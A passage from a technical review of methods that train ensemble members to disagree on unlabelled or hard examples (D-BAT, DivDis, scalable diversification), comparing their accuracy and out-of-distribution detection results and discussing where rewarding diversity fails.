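The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn from each network's prediction. Suppose the first network predicts $p_1=0.9$. If the second also predicts 0.9, the probability is $0.09+0.09=0.18$ and the penalty is 1.71. If the second predicts 0.1, the probability is $0.81+0.01=0.82$ and the penalty is 0.20. Moving the second prediction from 0.9 to 0.1 also moves the ensemble's average from 0.9 to 0.5. If the first network is undecided, with $p_1=0.5$, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second predicts, so D-BAT does not encourage disagreement. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one network's most probable class as the first class and groups all the others together.

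Training networks to disagree can counter simplicity bias, as in the earlier example of red squares and blue circles. The first network learns the colour rule. If the unlabelled images are blue squares and red circles, the second network avoids the penalty by calling the squares A and the circles B. The shape rule is the simplest rule that does this and fits the training labels. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for an idealised version with two binary features. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the features conflict.

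Most of their results concern accuracy. In the first two tasks in the table, each image combines a digit and a photograph. Both predict the label in training, but only the photograph does in the test. The third task is to find tumours in tissue from a new hospital. For D-BAT, the table gives the accuracy of the better of two networks.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test source | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
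|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits with cars and trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On photographs of household and office items, where no single misleading cue dominates by design, D-BAT gained at most one percentage point.

There is less evidence on uncertainty. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as the unlabelled data, and tested them on CIFAR-100. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout often gave the unfamiliar images a top probability above 90%, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 70%. D-BAT's accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the deep ensemble.

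Detection depends on confidence on familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones, so lower confidence on unfamiliar images does not guarantee better detection. D-BAT also had an advantage because it was the only one of the three methods that used the unlabelled images. A single network trained to be unsure about those images might have done as well. Anumasa and colleagues describe an older technique of this kind, Outlier Exposure, which improves detection by training on a separate set of anomalous examples.

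### Independent answers and a choice between them

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, also uses unlabelled examples, but it trains several heads on one backbone at the same time. It trains them to give independent answers on these examples rather than opposite ones, because two heads that always give opposite answers could still rely on the same feature.

Its penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers across the whole unlabelled set, whereas the mutual information used earlier compares the members' predictions on one input. Suppose each head labels half of the images A and half B. If the heads agree on every image, or disagree on every image, one head's answer determines the other's and the penalty is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The penalty is zero if the heads agree on half of the images that the first head labels A and half of those it labels B, because one head's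 answer then gives no information about the other's. A second term keeps the proportions of the labels realistic, which prevents a head from labelling every unlabelled image A.

DivDis then finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them (16 by default), and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on those labels. The test used photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis was 82.4% accurate and a plain ensemble was 34.8% accurate. Using labels to choose between two ordinary networks gave 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ.

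This is strong evidence that diversity can help find a better classifier, but DivDis keeps only the head it chooses, so users can't use disagreement between heads to tell when an image is unfamiliar.

### Hard training examples in place of outside data

Unlabelled data that clearly differ from the training set are hard to find when the training set is as varied as ImageNet. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore ask the members to disagree on hard training examples. They apply the D-BAT penalty to every training example $n$ with a weight of

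$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on the example and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the batch. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with twice that loss gets a weight of 1. Later, when the average is 0.5, an example with twice that loss gets a weight of 4. The pressure to disagree thus grows once the ensemble is good enough to tell which examples are hard.

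To save computation, they compare one random pair of members per batch and train only the last two layers of each member, on top of a shared pretrained vision transformer. With five members, a pass through the data took 53 seconds, versus 585 seconds when they compared every pair.

They measure disagreement by taking the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adding these up (the paper also divides by the number of classes, which does not change the ranking):

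$$\sum_c\max_m p_m(c)$$

The sum is 1 if all members make the same prediction and rises to $M$ if each is certain of a different class. For the two members at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.8.

The table compares ensembles of five networks trained on ImageNet. The columns on the right give the AUROC for detecting wild species, other new classes, and strongly distorted images of known classes. "Confidence" is the highest probability in the ensemble's average prediction, and "diversity" is the sum above.

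| Ensemble | Score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Wild species | Other new classes | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Confidence | 85.5% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 83.5% |
| Plain | Diversity | 85.5% | 59.2% | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| Varied training settings | Confidence | 85.5% | 96.9% | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| D-BAT | Diversity | 85.2% | 97.1% | 93.9% | 85.0% |
| DivDis | Diversity | 85.2% | 96.9% | 93.9% | 85.1% |
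| Hard examples | Diversity | 82.9% or 1.0% | 97.7% | 94.1% | 89.4% |

Training for disagreement turned the diversity score from a nearly useless detector into a very good one. The gains over the best plain ensemble, which varied the training settings and used confidence as the score, were much smaller, at 0.8, 1.8 and 3.3 percentage points. The plain ensembles were also weak baselines, because their members shared most of their layers instead of being separate networks.

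The last row has two accuracies because Rubinstein and colleagues report two ensembles, the one that best detected new classes and the one that best detected distorted images. The ensemble for distorted images classified only 1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and its five members gave five different labels to practically every image, familiar or not. Their average diversity score was still slightly higher on distorted images (4.46) than on ordinary ones (3.98), which raises the AUROC even though the ensemble is useless as a classifier.

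The ensemble for new classes was much closer to the goal. On average, its members gave 1.36 different labels to an ordinary image and 4.68 to an image of a wild species. With a weaker backbone (ResNet-18), the method improved AUROC by only about one percentage point over a plain ensemble.

Adding members to an ensemble can improve accuracy on unusual images while making out-of-distribution detection worse. Going from 5 to 50 members raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that mislead ordinary classifiers, from 42.4% to 50.1%, but lowered the AUROC for detecting wild species from 97.7% to 93.4%.

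Rubinstein and colleagues report that mutual information detected wild species with an AUROC of only 58.6%, which is hard to reconcile with their diversity scores. The average score on those images was 4.06, which is possible only if the members' average mutual information was at least 0.86 nats. On ordinary images the score was 1.54, which implies an average of at most 0.42 nats. Mutual information should therefore have separated the two sets much better, unless the figures come from different ensembles.

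### The cost to members that are already right

The strongest evidence against training for diversity comes from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They rewarded or penalised diversity on the labelled training examples themselves, in 574 ensembles. One of their four objectives is

$$\frac1M\sum_m\ell(p_m)\;+\;\gamma\left(\frac1M\sum_m\ell(p_m)-\ell(\bar p)\right)$$

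where $\ell$ is the log loss. The bracket is the amount by which averaging lowers the loss, which they use as the measure of diversity. It is zero when the members give the correct class the same probability. A negative $\gamma$ rewards diversity, a positive one penalises it, and zero gives ordinary training. The other three objectives use different measures, including the usual mutual information.

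The table shows how often each change raised or lowered the ensemble's accuracy on test images by more than chance would explain. The large networks include ResNet-18, and the small ones include a ResNet with eight layers.

| Change to training | Networks | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward diversity | Small | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Reward diversity | Large | 10% | 29% | 61% |
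| Penalise diversity | Small | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Penalise diversity | Large | 24% | 50% | 26% |

The harm extended beyond accuracy, with similar trends in calibration error, log loss and the Brier score. On ImageNet, rewarding diversity with $\gamma=-0.9$ lowered the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks from 71.5% to 70.2%.

Members can get worse because the modified objective penalizes a badly wrong member much less when the others are right. With $\gamma=-0.9$, the objective is 10% of the members' average loss plus 90% of the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose three members give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The loss is 1.16 under ordinary training but 0.38 under the modified objective.

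Abe and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large networks to confident, correct predictions. If four members all give the right class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. The members can become more diverse only if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, the average probability falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.11. Large networks make many such confident, correct predictions, while small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, which diversity can improve.

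Abe and colleagues found that rewarding diversity can do harm because it also affects predictions that would have been correct. An ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the modified ensembles were most diverse. This was true of both small and large networks, but the large networks had more correct predictions to lose.

By the same explanation, rewarding diversity should be safer in regression, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 large regression ensembles. This fits the good results for MOD, a regression method, although MOD also rewards spread on different inputs.

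The study is less relevant to D-BAT, because D-BAT trains members to disagree on unlabelled examples from another source, whereas the penalties in this study act on examples whose labels the members should learn. The out-of-distribution test measured accuracy on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, not the detection of new classes. In their review of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues find improvements for D-BAT, DivDis and a method for detecting new classes, and attribute these improvements to the additional data.

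Giving hard examples more weight also partly answers the objection. An example that the ensemble already classifies correctly and confidently has a loss near zero, so the ensemble members are under almost no pressure to disagree on it. The detector for new classes still lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Abe and colleagues also studied diversity that does not require worse members, building more than 1,000 ensembles from networks with different architectures but similar performance. At a given level of member performance, ensembles that mixed architectures did slightly better than those that used only one. Using stronger networks helped far more, even though their predictions were more similar. The same held on distorted ImageNet images. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from better architectures than from varied ones.

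### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data and the network

Even with outside data, the methods can fail if the data have the wrong mixture of features. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading cue matched the true label in the unlabelled set. D-BAT worked best when the cue was always wrong, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. At other match rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points on images that combine digits with photographs.

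In the coloured shapes example, if every unlabelled image is a blue square or a red circle, the colour and shape rules disagree on all of them. D-BAT rewards this, but DivDis gives the pair its maximum penalty, because each network's answer can be inferred from the other's. If half of the unlabelled images are instead red squares and blue circles, as in training, the two rules agree on that half. DivDis then gives the pair its lowest penalty, but D-BAT pushes the second network to disagree with the first on the familiar images too, which conflicts with the training labels.

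A developer usually cannot measure this proportion, because that requires knowing which cue is misleading. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion and mixing the two penalties based on the estimate.

The choice of network mattered almost as much. On the bird photographs and the household and office items, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would work. Adding members to the ensemble did not help. With the second-best combination on the bird photographs, D-BAT's best member was 57.1% accurate whether the ensemble had two members or five.

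The best network even depended on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and built two unlabelled sets from CIFAR-10 images. With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the second, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18.

These experiments measured the accuracy of the best member, which can be poor even when the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is good. If the second network's answers for blue squares are no better than guesses, it is useless as a classifier, but its disagreement with the first network still lowers the ensemble's confidence. Rubinstein and colleagues found some direct evidence that the choice of unlabelled images affects the detection of unfamiliar images less than it affects accuracy. When they took DivDis's unlabelled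 images from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, instead of ImageNet-A, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 45.2% to 41.8%, while the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Disagreement without a plausible alternative

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not ensure that any member of an ensemble gives sensible answers. Suppose two unfamiliar images both have the correct label A. If three members answer AB, BA and BB, any two of them agree on at most one image, but none gets more than one right. More generally, for $n$ images with two classes, where $n$ is a power of two, there can be $2n-1$ members that agree pairwise on at most half of the images, with none of them more than 50% accurate.

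Flexible networks can in principle represent all these labellings, since the training data do not rule them out. But Benoit and colleagues found that the ensemble members trained with D-BAT and DivDis still followed rules that the architecture learns easily. Pagliardini and colleagues also expect the second network to use one of the next-simplest rules, not an arbitrary one. Whether such a rule is a plausible alternative depends on the architecture and pretraining, which is consistent with the large differences between networks.

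Methods that don't specify where members should disagree have less protection. Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles, which *probly* benchmarks, reward large weights everywhere, including on pixels that are black in every training image. Lighting one of those pixels could then change each member's scores by a large amount that differs between members, much as in the sampled Bayesian networks described earlier.

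Members can also satisfy a disagreement penalty by recognising which images come from the unlabelled set. Suppose all the unlabelled images of blue squares and red circles have a grey border and no training image does. The second network can follow colour when there is no border and reverse its answer when there is one. It then fits every label and disagrees on every unlabelled image without learning anything about shape. Both networks confidently answer B for a blue square without a border. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the training and unlabelled data apart is easier than learning a new feature.

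This failure would leave the ensemble prepared only for the shift used in training. D-BAT's results with unlabelled images from a different source than the test images suggest that the failure was not complete. On tumours, D-BAT kept about two thirds of its gain when the unlabelled tissue and the test tissue came from different hospitals. On digits with cars and trucks, it kept about a third when the unlabelled photographs showed animals and other objects. These gains are in accuracy and do not measure how far the disagreement carried over.

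Anumasa and colleagues approach both problems differently with the blurred training images described earlier. Separately trained networks already disagree about such images without being rewarded for it, so the disagreement is less likely to be an artefact of the penalty. They also varied the strength of the blur at random and do not claim that blurred images resemble those the system will meet in use.

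### How much disagreement to ask for

One reason to train ensemble members to disagree is the proof, mentioned earlier, that disagreement can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an example in which the data leave open whether the probability of class 1 in some region is $\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$, with equal odds. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, half the members of a faithful ensemble would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9, which gives a mutual information of 0.368 nats. But a single network minimises its expected log loss by predicting 0.5. If training works well, every member therefore converges to 0.5 and the mutual information falls to zero, even though the right probability is still unknown.

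The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the collapse affects only uses that depend on disagreement between members, such as joint predictions and active learning. Adding a reward for disagreement could keep the members' predictions different, but the log loss does not determine how different they should be.

Gillis and colleagues (2025) also observed diversity collapsing during ordinary training. They propose using their variance-gated measures to detect this and to decide when to intervene to keep an ensemble diverse. They do not set a target for diversity either.

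Developers therefore have to tune the strength of the reward, and familiar data are of only limited help. With MOD, a $\gamma$ that is much too large raises the log loss on familiar examples, because the error bars become too wide there as well. With a smaller $\gamma$, developers cannot tell from held-out familiar data whether the spread in a region without training data is twice or half what it should be. On ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues found that both diversity and detection jumped as the strength rose from about 0.1 to 10. They could identify the best strength for detection because they had the unfamiliar test images, which a developer facing an unknown shift does not have.

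Training can also discourage disagreement. In 2026, Gillis and colleagues applied their variance gates during training as well, with a learned sensitivity, to suppress predictions on which the members disagree. This suits a system that has to choose one dependable label, whereas D-BAT and MOD are meant to preserve alternatives consistent with the data.
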